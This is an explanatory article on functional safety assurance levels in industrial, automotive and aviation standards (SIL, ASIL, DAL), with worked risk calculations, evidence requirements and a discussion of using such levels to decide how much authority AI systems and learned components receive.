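# Safety Assurance Levels as a Model for Deciding How Much Authority to Give AI Systems

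## Functional safety and what an assurance level is

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Engineers of chemical plants, cars, aircraft, weapons and reactors rely on many such systems and have to decide how much proof they need that each one will work. Most of these industries use assurance levels, which are grades that tie the consequences of a failure to the evidence the builders must produce. Industrial equipment has safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding), road vehicles have automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL A to D, with D the most demanding), and civil aviation has design or development assurance levels (DAL A to E, with A the most demanding). People who build and regulate AI systems face a related decision about how much a system may do on its own, and some of them have looked to assurance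 levels for a model.

### A pressure trip

A steel vessel in a chemical plant receives gas through an inlet pipe. An ordinary control system keeps the pressure steady by adjusting the flow. A separate protection system does nothing on most days, because its only task is to shut off the gas when the pressure passes a set limit. Engineers call this shutoff a trip. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) sketches the usual arrangement, in which pressure sensors feed a programmable safety controller that applies an if-then rule and closes a shutdown valve.

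The hazard, meaning the source of possible harm, is the gas under pressure. Harm covers injury to people and damage to their health; *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) also counts damage to property and the environment. Severity is how bad the harm would be. A burst vessel could kill everyone nearby, while a leaking gasket might stop production for a few hours. Risk combines severity with frequency, which puts rare, catastrophic reactor meltdowns and common, less severe car crashes on the same scale.

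No design eliminates risk, so engineers aim for tolerable risk, the level that a society accepts in a given context. The National Academies committee points out that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service. Engineers do not decide this level alone, and the standards they follow generally do not set it. John Brazendale of the UK's Health and Safety Executive explained, in describing the draft of the main industrial standard, that the acceptable level of safety was a legal matter outside the standard's scope (Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*).

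The trip is a safety function, an action that a system must perform to keep risk at the accepted level. In an introductory guide, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) distinguishes what a safety function does from its safety integrity, which is how likely the system is to perform the function when it should. Engineers must specify both. The guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the safety function must cut power to the motor and apply the brake to stop the blade within one second. The function must meet safety integrity level (SIL) 2. Analysts derive this requirement from the injury a failure could cause, which might be a bruise or an amputated hand, and from how often operators lift the cover.

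Both requirements apply to the whole chain of equipment. For the vessel, this means the sensors, wiring, controller and valve, plus any critical action a human operator must take. If the valve sticks, the system can't protect anyone, even if the controller works perfectly.

Functional safety covers protective measures that work by responding to an input. A thicker vessel wall would also guard against bursting, but it isn't functional safety because it has no input to respond to. Similarly, IEC counts a sensor that cuts the power to an overheating motor as functional safety, but not heat-resistant insulation in the same motor. The guide gives priority to measures that eliminate a hazard through design. A protection system deals with whatever hazard remains.

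### Random and systematic failure

Suppose the pressure rises and the valve stays open. The cause may be a worn-out part, such as a corroded spring or a dead sensor. This is called a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a given spring will break, but a manufacturer with records on thousands of springs can estimate how often they break. A plant can also fit a second valve in case the first fails.

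The other possibility is that the trip worked as built, but its builders made a mistake. An engineer may have entered the limit in the wrong units or left the start-up phase out of the specification. This is a systematic failure, which comes from a mistake in specification, design, code or training and recurs whenever its trigger does. Adding a second, identical controller does not help, because it contains the same mistake and will fail at the same moment.

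Brazendale describes an accident at a computer-controlled chemicals plant. A reactor gas valve opened although neither the program nor any operator had commanded it, and the waste gas line ruptured and released noxious gas. The valve was in working order. Investigators traced the fault to a missing ground connection on one data line, which left an output card without its own address, so it responded to commands meant for a different card. The omission affected two gas valves and had been present since the plant commissioned the control system six years earlier. Only a particular combination of plant states could expose the fault, so the years without an accident showed only that this combination had not yet occurred.

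Mistakes of this kind may be the larger part of the problem. The Health and Safety Executive analysed 34 control system incidents and found that the primary cause was in the specification in 44.1% of cases and in changes made after commissioning in 20.6%. Design and implementation accounted for 14.7%, operation and maintenance for another 14.7%, and installation and commissioning for 5.9%. Brazendale warned that the sample was too small to be statistically significant, although he cited studies of software that pointed the same way. He put the emphasis on preventing mistakes during the work because testing a finished system against a wrong specification will not reveal the error.

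Engineers can calculate a rate for random failures but usually not for systematic ones, which is a problem for any scheme that expresses safety as a number. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition of the industrial standard, acknowledges this. It still allows builders to claim that a function has reached its target failure rate if they have met all the requirements in the standard. For software, the number attached to a SIL is therefore a convention based on engineering experience, not a measurement. In Operations Engineer's *Safety all the way through*, a practitioner named Burwood says, "You don't quantify the performance of code." Assessors instead rely on audits and on measures that prevent errors from being introduced.

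### From severity to permission

An assurance level is a grade that analysts assign to a function, and it determines how much evidence the function's builders must produce. The grade applies to the function as a whole. A vendor who advertises a "SIL 2 sensor" is using the term loosely, because under the 2025 draft a part of a safety function does not receive its own final SIL. If one controller serves several functions with different levels, the highest level applies to the entire system unless the builders have kept the functions sufficiently independent.

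Discussions of these grades often run together three steps that happen at different times and answer different questions.

The level depends mainly on how severe the consequences would be if the trip failed to act, though other factors usually matter too, as the blade and its cover show. Analysts work out these consequences before anyone designs the trip. A vessel beside a busy control room calls for a higher level than the same vessel in an empty field. At this stage the level is only a requirement, not a measure of the equipment's quality, because the equipment may not exist yet.

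The assurance level determines what evidence the builders must provide. A higher level requires them to use stricter design and checking methods, document more, and bring in reviewers who are more independent of the project. The builders can still fail to meet these requirements, so assigning SIL 3 to a controller does not in itself improve it.

Before a system can be used, someone has to review the builders' evidence and decide whether it is enough. In IEC's scheme, competent and adequately independent people do this in a functional safety assessment, after the builders have shown that each function meets its level. The form of approval depends on the industry. The National Academies committee places certification last in its list of assessment steps and observes that only some sectors and jurisdictions require a specific certificate. Elsewhere, the plant's owner may decide whether to start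 up.

Keeping the steps separate prevents the common error of treating a good record as a reason to lower the level. Even if the trip has worked for ten years, a burst vessel would still kill the same people, so the required level stays the same. The record may help to show that the trip meets that level. To lower the level, the plant would have to reduce the harm a burst could do, for instance by storing less gas or moving the control room. Engineers have also needed reminding that the level a function requires is separate from what its builders have achieved. Among the main changes in the next edition of its standard, IEC lists a clearer separation of the required SIL from "systematic capability", which is how well an element's design and development guard against systematic failure.

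### Three standards

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that electrical, electronic or programmable systems carry out, in any industry. IEC intended it both for direct use and as a base for industry-specific versions. The standard grew out of work by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which issued a booklet on microprocessors in industry in 1981 and fuller guidelines in 1987. The response to those guidelines showed a demand for a generic standard. The first edition began to appear in 1998, and the second (IEC, 2010) replaced it and is still the published one. Voting on the first part of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC had not yet published that part (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date. The scope will include a clarification on artificial intelligence for the first time. The operators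 of the pressure vessel would mostly work from IEC 61511, the process industry's version.

ISO 26262 adapts the approach to road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published it in 2011 and revised it in 2018. It applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It defines the ASIL grades and, below them, a category called QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough. A third edition is under way, but ISO still had the vocabulary part at the working-draft stage in March 2026, and the safety company UL advised readers not to expect a release before 2027 (UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024)). The standard deals with malfunctions, while a companion, ISO 21448, covers cases in which nothing breaks but the vehicle meets a situation beyond its abilities, a frequent problem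 with machine-learned perception systems.

DO-178C is the aviation standard for software aboard aircraft. RTCA, a US non-profit body, issued the current edition in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. The first DO-178 dates from the early 1980s, well before IEC 61508, so the aviation scheme is related to the industrial one but not derived from it. DO-178C covers only software and contains no method for judging what a failure would do to an aircraft. That judgement comes from the aircraft safety assessment, in which engineers start from the loss or malfunction of an aircraft function, such as braking or the display of altitude, and trace it down to the equipment and programs that could cause it. They then give each software team a level from A to E. The team has no say in its level, which makes DO-178C an unusually clear example of treating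 severity and evidence separately.

### Authority and learned components

Automation authority is what a system may decide or do without a person approving it or having a chance to stop it. The pressure trip has complete authority to close one valve, and it does so without approval because an operator might respond too late. It cannot reopen the valve, change the pressure limit or shut down a neighbouring plant. A screen that only warned the operator of rising pressure would have no authority, but it could still do harm if the operator trusted a wrong reading. IEC's guide counts decision-support tools as safety-related systems where erroneous results affect safety. Authority and severity are therefore separate, although a system with more authority generally leaves people fewer chances to catch its mistakes.

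A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. An engineer could replace the trip's fixed limit with a neural network trained on years of plant records to recognise the early signs of overpressure. The network might well act sooner than the old rule, but no one would have written down the rule it follows, so a reviewer could not check it line by line. The National Academies committee describes the data as the specification of correct behaviour for such a component, and says this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Most of the network's failures would be systematic, because a mistake in the trained model is present in every copy and recurs whenever an input triggers it.

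Myklebust and colleagues expect that plants will rarely put AI inside a safety function of this kind. They list the extra work it would require, including preparing the data, testing the trained model, and monitoring its inputs for changes during operation, and note that existing functional safety standards do not cover these phases. Outside plants, learned components already have other kinds of authority. They steer cars, and software agents send email and make purchases through their users' accounts.

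In established practice, engineers start with a function and ask how much evidence it requires. One could instead start with an AI system and the existing evidence about it, and ask which functions it may perform and how freely, given the harm its errors would do. With little evidence, an agent might be allowed to read a company's files and suggest changes to them. Its builders would have to show much more before it could delete those files or move money. For this to work, someone must be able to say in advance how much harm the system's errors would do, which is straightforward for a valve but much harder for an agent that takes on whatever task its user types in. Someone must also be able to produce evidence about a learned component that deserves the trust engineers now place in prescribed methods of design and review.

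## How the consequences of a failure set the required level

Process plants, car makers and aircraft manufacturers each follow a written procedure for setting the required level. Analysts in all three industries list possible failures and judge how bad the outcome of each would be. The industries differ in what else they consider, such as how many other safeguards exist or whether a driver could regain control, so a level in one industry does not mean the same as a level in another.

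### Industrial plants

The risk graph, a decision tree, is one of the quickest methods IEC 61508 describes for choosing a SIL. For the pressure vessel, an analyst rates the consequence of a burst on a scale from minor injury to many deaths. The analyst then judges how often people are nearby, whether they could get away in time, and how likely a burst would be if the plant had no trip. The answers lead to a SIL from 1 to 4, or to a finding that the plant needs no special safety function or that a single one would not be enough. Terms such as "rare" mean little until a company attaches numbers to them and checks that the resulting levels reduce the risk to what it has agreed to accept.

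Layer-of-protection analysis uses arithmetic instead of the branches. Analysts identify the independent safeguards between a disturbance and an accident, estimate how often each would fail, and assign the risk reduction still needed to the safety function. Myklebust and colleagues place this allocation between the hazard analysis and the specification of the safety system.

Suppose that faults in the ordinary control system push the vessel past its pressure limit once every five years. A mechanical relief valve, which vents gas when the pressure forces it open, fails 1 time in 100. The company will tolerate one fatal burst in a million years.

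- Bursts per year without the trip: 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002
- Highest acceptable failure probability for the trip: 0.000001 ÷ 0.002 = 0.0005

The trip's average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) may therefore be at most 5 in 10,000. SIL 1 covers PFDs between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The trip needs SIL 3, which covers PFDs between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

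Severity affects this calculation only through the tolerable accident rate. If the likely harm were smaller and the company could accept one burst in 100,000 years, the same calculation would give SIL 2. The other safeguards matter just as much, even though they don't make a burst less deadly. Without the relief valve, the trip would have to fail no more than 5 times in a million demands. That is stricter than even SIL 4 covers, so the plant would need a different design or another layer of protection.

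The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If a deposit blocked both the relief valve and the pressure sensors, a common-cause failure, the estimate of 0.002 bursts a year would be far too low. The demand rate is also an estimate, but with the other figures fixed, the required level stays at SIL 3 for any rate between one demand every ten years and one a year.

### Road vehicles

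In a car, the driver is often the last safeguard, and ISO 26262 brings the driver into the grading. The procedure appears in the standard's third part, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), under the name hazard analysis and risk assessment. Analysts combine a malfunction with a driving situation and rate the result on three factors. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, set out the classes as follows:

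- Severity is the extent of injury to the vehicle's occupants or to others nearby, such as cyclists. S0 means no injuries, S1 light or moderate injuries, S2 severe injuries that people will probably survive, and S3 injuries that are fatal or that people may not survive.
- Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. E0 means that the situation is practically inconceivable. For most drivers, E1 situations arise less than once a year and E2 situations a few times a year. An average driver meets E3 situations at least once a month and E4 situations on almost every drive.
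- Controllability is the likelihood that the driver or other people at risk can avoid the harm. C0 means that they generally can. At C1, at least 99% of drivers or other road users can usually do so, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than 90%.

A rating of S0, E0 or C0 means that the event needs no ASIL. The table gives the result for every other combination.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
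|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

If the three class numbers add up to 10, the result is ASIL D. A sum of 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

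A fault could make a car brake at full force on a motorway. A lorry behind could hit it hard enough to kill, which is S3. The car's driver cannot release the brakes, and the lorry driver may have only a second to react, which suggests C3. Analysts could still assign this fault different levels. Many people use fast roads on almost every drive, so one analyst could choose E4 and reach ASIL D. Another might count only the occasions when a heavy vehicle is close behind, choose E3 and reach ASIL C. A third might also choose E3 but expect the occupants to survive, which would lower the result to ASIL B.

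Analysts assume the brakes malfunction and ask what would follow, so the probability of a malfunction is not one of the three factors. A potentially fatal malfunction can still be rated QM if the dangerous situation is rare and nearly all drivers could recover. Removing the driver changes the controllability rating and therefore the required level.

### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grade "failure conditions", states of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors. Their current guidance for large aeroplanes is in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced a 1988 version, and in the EASA text revised by *CS-25 Amendment 24*. The two agencies use the same five classes and nearly identical probability targets. The encyclopedia article *AC 25.1309-1* gives the matching DALs.

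| Failure condition | Typical effects | Allowed average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
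| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less | A |

If a fault showed both pilots the same wrong altitude, with no warning, as they descended through cloud, they could fly into the ground, so analysts would class the condition as catastrophic. A single blank screen might be classed as only minor or major, because the pilots would notice it and turn to another instrument. Analysts must therefore consider each way a function can go wrong, because a convincing false reading may do more harm than no reading.

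According to EASA, the target of one in a billion started from historical evidence of about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. Aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of these. Regulators decided that systems on a new design should do no worse, which meant at most one serious accident in ten million hours. They then assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's account, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one in a billion per flight hour. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would therefore have three times the allowed rate of serious accidents from its systems.

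Even if a catastrophic condition is unlikely, the FAA requires that no single failure lead to it. The FAA treats its numerical targets as guidelines, and meeting them provides some evidence of compliance but may not be enough. For complex systems, which engineers cannot test exhaustively, it tells manufacturers to use development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. The severity of the possible effects determines how rigorous that work must be.

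The usual guide to this work is *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), from the engineering society SAE International. EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) accepts it as equivalent to the European document ED-79B. The corresponding American circular, the FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), recognises the previous revision, ARP4754A.

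### Why the levels cannot be equated

Suppose a failure would kill one person other than a flight crew member. On an aircraft, the failure would normally count as hazardous and call for DAL B. In a car, the severity would be S3, and the result could be anything from QM to ASIL D, depending on exposure and controllability. In a plant, the failure might call for no SIL if other safeguards already made such a death rare enough, or a high SIL if there were no other safeguards.

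These differences follow from what each level measures. A SIL measures the risk reduction still needed after analysts have counted the other safeguards. An ASIL combines the severity of the harm with how often the dangerous situation occurs and how well people can cope with it. A DAL is based on the worst credible effect on the aircraft and its occupants, although designers can later assign lower levels to some parts if they are independent.

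Industrial and aviation levels cannot be matched by failure rate either, because the aviation rate is for an outcome that several systems may help to cause, not for a single safety function. For safety functions that operate continuously, IEC 61508 uses the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH). The strictest end of SIL 4 is one dangerous failure per billion hours, the same number as the aviation target for catastrophic conditions.

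The aviation figure also doesn't measure what DAL A achieves. *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017) records manufacturers' objections to EASA's proposal to include development assurance in its statement of safety objectives. Boeing warned that the proposal's explanatory wording could suggest a relationship between a failure's probability and its DAL, and EASA agreed. Airbus argued that assigning a DAL was not a safety objective, and EASA withdrew the disputed text. The strictest probability target is called "extremely improbable", and EASA replied that for development errors this term translates into a level of confidence in the development process, such as DAL A.

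The National Academies committee uses SILs across industries, suggesting SIL 1 for traffic lights and SIL 4 for an aircraft's electronic flight controls. These levels give a fair impression of the stakes, but compliance with SIL 4 would not show that flight software had met the objectives for DAL A. Nuclear regulators have their own categories, which raise the same problem. For AI, a demand for "SIL 3" is therefore incomplete unless it also states how often the system will face a dangerous situation and what other safeguards exist.

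### Disagreement between assessors

Khastgir and colleagues tested whether experienced people agree on the ASIL for a hazardous event. They recruited 12 practitioners from North America and Europe, eight of whom were functional safety specialists who had taken part in ISO 26262 committee discussions. Working in three groups of four, the participants rated two hazardous events in four 25-minute rounds. Both events involved a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals. The researchers mixed the groups after the first and third rounds, and gave the participants rules for rating severity and controllability before the third.

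| Round | Rules provided | Pod travels into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes when it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different ratings, two levels apart at most | Three different ratings, two levels apart at most |
| 4 | Yes | Three different ratings, two levels apart at most | A, A, A |

The gap in the second round is the most serious. One group's rating of the collision would have exempted the builders from the requirements of ISO 26262, while the other two groups' rating would have imposed the second-strictest set. All three groups rated the severity as S3, meaning that the collision could kill, so the gap came from their ratings of the other factors.

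The rules helped less than Khastgir and colleagues had expected. After they introduced the rules, disagreement about controllability increased for both events. They had written no rules for exposure because they thought everyone would choose E4, but the groups differed on that too. The result in the fourth round was unanimous even though two groups had rated the severity of the braking event as S1 and the third as S2.

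The experiment shows that committee experience and a shared table were not enough to produce agreement. It had only three groups, two events and an unusual vehicle, so it cannot show how often assessors disagree in industry. The absence of a driver also made controllability unusually hard to judge.

Better agreement would not prove that the ratings were right. The researchers told participants not to question the rules, some of which look odd. Under the rules, the pod counted as easier to control at 11 to 16 km/h than at lower speeds in eight of the twelve combinations of braking force, distance and time to collision. Assessors who followed the rules perfectly would have agreed on a debatable answer. Khastgir and colleagues acknowledge the general point, citing a review of quantitative risk analyses that found significant differences between teams. According to the review, a compulsory method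 would make results more comparable without ensuring their accuracy.

Development costs can also bias the ratings. Higher ASILs make development more expensive, and Khastgir and colleagues report that the car industry is always under pressure to reach lower ones. A second, independent team could check the first team's assumptions, but Khastgir and colleagues consider this impractical given the industry's deadlines and budgets. In aviation, the certification authority is involved early. EASA expects manufacturers to coordinate with it when they classify failure conditions, so someone without a stake in the development budget can object.

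### Hazards and harms outside the classification

A function receives a level only for the hazards that analysts have listed, and analysts miss some hazards when they list failures one at a time. Kemmann's dissertation on the ISO 26262 procedure showed that analysts who ignored simultaneous failures of several services arrived at insufficient safety goals. EASA similarly warns that, in aircraft, conditions that are minor or major individually may be hazardous in combination.

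The ASIL procedure also leaves out hazards that arise without a malfunction, which ISO 21448 covers. Autoware Foundation's *Risk Assessment*, which deals with low-speed self-driving vehicles, puts these hazards in a separate analysis. A high ASIL for a pedestrian detector's computer would therefore be little evidence of how well the detector recognises people. Aviation analyses are broader, since EASA asks analysts to include normal responses to unusual external conditions.

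Sometimes analysts can identify a hazard but cannot describe its circumstances well enough to grade it. Escape slides and emergency lighting matter only in an evacuation, and evacuations vary so much that the FAA could not define scenarios for assessing these systems. It exempted them from the usual rule linking severity to probability and instead requires specific design features or reliability demonstrations.

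The scales also differ in which harms they cover. Process companies can draw separate risk graphs for environmental damage and lost equipment. The automotive severity scale covers only injury to people. The aviation classes cover safety margins, the crew's workload and harm to people, and a catastrophic failure usually involves loss of the aircraft. If an AI agent published a bank's customer records or emptied a company's accounts, the failure would rate S0 on the automotive scale and get no ASIL.

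## What evidence each level demands

Developers must show that they have met the level analysts have set. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require calculated failure rates for the hardware and evidence that the development methods were strict enough for the level. DO-178C requires evidence only about the development work and sets no failure rates.

### Industrial hardware

IEC 61508 gives each SIL a PFD band for functions that, like the pressure trip, face less than about one demand a year, and a PFH band for functions that act more often or run continuously. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, lists both bands. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) also gives the factor by which a function with a given PFD reduces risk.

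| SIL | PFD | Risk reduction | PFH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

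The two bands for each SIL describe similar performance. *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) explains that a year has roughly 10,000 hours. A function that faces one demand a year and has a PFD of 1 in 10,000 therefore fails dangerously about once in 100 million hours.

A broken part in a trip can go unnoticed until someone tests it, so the PFD depends on the testing schedule as well as the part. Suppose the vessel's shutoff valve develops a hidden, dangerous fault once in 200 years on average, and technicians test it every year. When they find a fault, it will have been there for half a year on average. The valve is therefore out of action for half a year in every 200, which gives it a PFD of 0.0025, but the whole trip needs a PFD of 0.0005. Monthly tests would lower the valve's PFD to about 0.0002, leaving about 0.0003 for the sensors and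 controller. Lundteigen points out that frequent testing compensates for unreliable equipment without making it more reliable.

The result is only as accurate as the failure rates that go into it. Angela Summers of the firm SIS-TECH cites industry guidelines in which manufacturers' theoretical figures for pressure transmitters were three to ten times better than those in plant operators' own records. IEC 61508 guards against such optimism by also setting a minimum hardware fault tolerance, the number of dangerous faults a group of parts can have and still do its job. For example, two valves in line tolerate one fault because either can stop the gas.

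The minimum depends on the SIL, on how complex the parts are, and on their safe failure fraction, which is the share of failures that either put the equipment into a safe state or trigger a diagnostic alarm soon enough for someone to act. Simple parts, such as most valves, fail in well-understood ways. Controllers and most other devices containing software count as complex. The table gives the highest SIL that each arrangement can support.

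| Safe failure fraction | Simple parts, tolerating 0 / 1 / 2 faults | Complex parts, tolerating 0 / 1 / 2 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60% | SIL 1 / 2 / 3 | Not allowed / SIL 1 / 2 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 2 / 3 / 4 | SIL 1 / 2 / 3 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 | SIL 2 / 3 / 4 |
| Over 99% | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 |

Lundteigen gives the example of a pressure trip with complex sensors (85%), a complex controller (95%) and a simple valve (62%). At SIL 2, the trip needs two sensors, one controller and one valve. Under the same table, SIL 3 would require three sensors, two controllers and two valves, even if fewer were enough by the PFD calculation.

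Manufacturers with extensive field records can use a simpler rule, which requires tolerance of one fault at SIL 3 and two at SIL 4. The certification company exida suggests that 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications is enough experience. A fleet of 1,000 devices would take 3.4 years to collect that much, and a hardware or software upgrade could invalidate the record.

### Industrial design and software

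Because redundant parts do not protect against systematic failures, IEC 61508 also grades each element's systematic capability from 1 to 4. A sensor might meet the failure-rate and fault-tolerance requirements for SIL 3, but if its systematic capability is 2, it can be used on its own only in functions up to SIL 2.

Manufacturers earn a systematic capability largely by using techniques listed in the standard's tables. For each SIL, the tables mark a technique as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended, or make no recommendation. Developers must explain why if they leave out a highly recommended technique, but they can replace a recommended one with a comparable technique without giving a reason.

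In Lundteigen's adapted tables, a strongly typed programming language, which lets the compiler catch many misuses of data, is highly recommended from SIL 1 to SIL 4, while systematic checks on error-prone parts of the language are highly recommended only at SIL 3 and 4. Developers must apply some techniques more thoroughly at higher levels. Project management is mandatory for hardware design at every level, but its required effectiveness rises from low at SIL 1 and 2 to medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. Formal methods, in which engineers write the specification as mathematics, are recommended from SIL 2 upwards, but developers may choose inspections or simulation instead.

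According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the tables in IEC 61508 highly recommend probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, although another part of the standard acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

Independent assessors then review the work, mostly by spot-checking the main documents. Lundteigen estimates that an assessment typically takes one or two people a few days of preparation and another day or two for the visit and interviews. In that time, the assessors can find missing analyses or unsuitable methods, but they cannot repeat the developers' checks.

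### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 also separates hardware from software. Its usual hardware targets are as follows, with those for ASIL B being recommendations.

| ASIL | Random hardware failures that defeat the safety goal, per hour | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No target | No target | No target |
| B | Under 1 in 10 million | At least 90% | At least 60% |
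| C | Under 1 in 10 million | At least 97% | At least 80% |
| D | Under 1 in 100 million | At least 99% | At least 90% |

The two percentages measure how well the design copes with faults. Suppose a damaged memory cell could command full braking on a motorway. A second processor that compares results and cancels the command would stop this fault from causing harm by itself. The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's failure rate that comes from faults that cannot violate the safety goal alone, either because of such protection or because they are harmless. The second processor could also fail unnoticed, and the car would drive normally until the memory failed too. The latent-fault metric excludes faults that can violate the safety goal alone, and is the share of the remaining failure rate that comes from faults that would not stay hidden like this, for instance because a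 self-test finds them at start-up.

The software tables use "++" for highly recommended, "+" for recommended and "o" for no recommendation. For unit tests, branch coverage, which requires tests to follow every branch in the code, is marked "+" at ASIL A and "++" at ASIL B to D. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a more demanding measure, is marked "++" only at ASIL D. The tables don't give a failure rate for either "+" or "++".

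### Aircraft software

DO-178C sets objectives and mostly lets developers choose how to meet them. For some objectives it requires independence, meaning that someone other than the author of an item must check it.

| DAL | Objectives | Objectives with independence | Code coverage that tests must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | MC/DC, decisions and statements |
| B | 69 | 18 | Decisions and statements |
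| C | 62 | 5 | Statements |
| D | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | 0 | 0 | None |

The number of objectives increases most between levels D and C. Level A has only two more objectives than B, but 12 more of its objectives require independent checking.

Developers make all this work traceable by linking each system requirement to detailed software requirements, then to the code that implements them and the tests that check it. If the system must warn pilots that two altitude readings differ, a reviewer can follow that requirement to the lines that compare the readings. The reviewer can also start from any line of code and look for the requirement that justifies it. A missing link may reveal a forgotten requirement or code that nobody asked for.

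According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, developers must test every requirement at level D, and from level C they must also test abnormal inputs. They then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. LDRA's *DO-178C Structural Coverage Analysis* defines the two simpler measures. Statement coverage means every executable statement has run at least once, and decision coverage means every decision has come out both true and false. According to an FAA report, these measurements are meant to assess how complete the requirements-based tests are and to help show that the software has no unintended functions.

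MC/DC applies only to level A. It requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, a program might permit reverse thrust after landing only if the pilot has selected it (A) and either sensors detect the aircraft's weight on its wheels (B) or the wheels are spinning (C). The decision "A and (B or C)" has eight possible combinations of conditions, but four tests are enough to meet the requirement.

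| Test | A: pilot selected it | B: weight on wheels | C: wheels spinning | Reverse thrust permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and give different results, so A can change the result by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. A decision with ten conditions would need at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

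Tests 1 and 2 alone would achieve decision coverage. If a programmer had reversed the wheel condition, so that C meant "not spinning", both tests would still pass. Test 3 would expose the error, because the program would permit reverse thrust with no weight on the wheels and no wheels spinning, as in flight.

Even complete MC/DC can miss an error. If the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "(A and B) or C", all four tests would pass and achieve full coverage of the faulty code. The program would then permit reverse thrust whenever the wheels were spinning, even if the pilot had not selected it. Replacing test 2 with one in which only the wheels are spinning would preserve full coverage and catch the mistake.

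MC/DC also helps developers check the requirements. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) notes that developers write the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so they can reach full coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code's branches. Any code that the tests cannot reach shows up as a gap. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that the industry relies on coverage partly because developers cannot try every input and nobody has found an objective test measure of software quality.

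### A software level is not a failure rate

The numerical targets apply to hardware and to whole functions. Engineers calculate a trip's PFD from the failure rates of its valves, sensors and electronics, with no term for the software. *Concepts and Requirements* (Lundteigen and Rausand) presents the SIL bands as measures for random hardware failures. DO-178C also states that developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate.

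Redmill describes a mistake that comes from confusing a SIL's development process with the reliability it specifies. A developer receives a SIL 3 requirement, follows the SIL 3 process and concludes that the system has SIL 3 reliability. This shows only that the team did the required work, which is a reason for more confidence but doesn't measure how often the system will fail. Redmill also found people who made the opposite mistake and called a system "SIL 2" because they had estimated its failure rate, whether or not anyone had followed the SIL 2 process.

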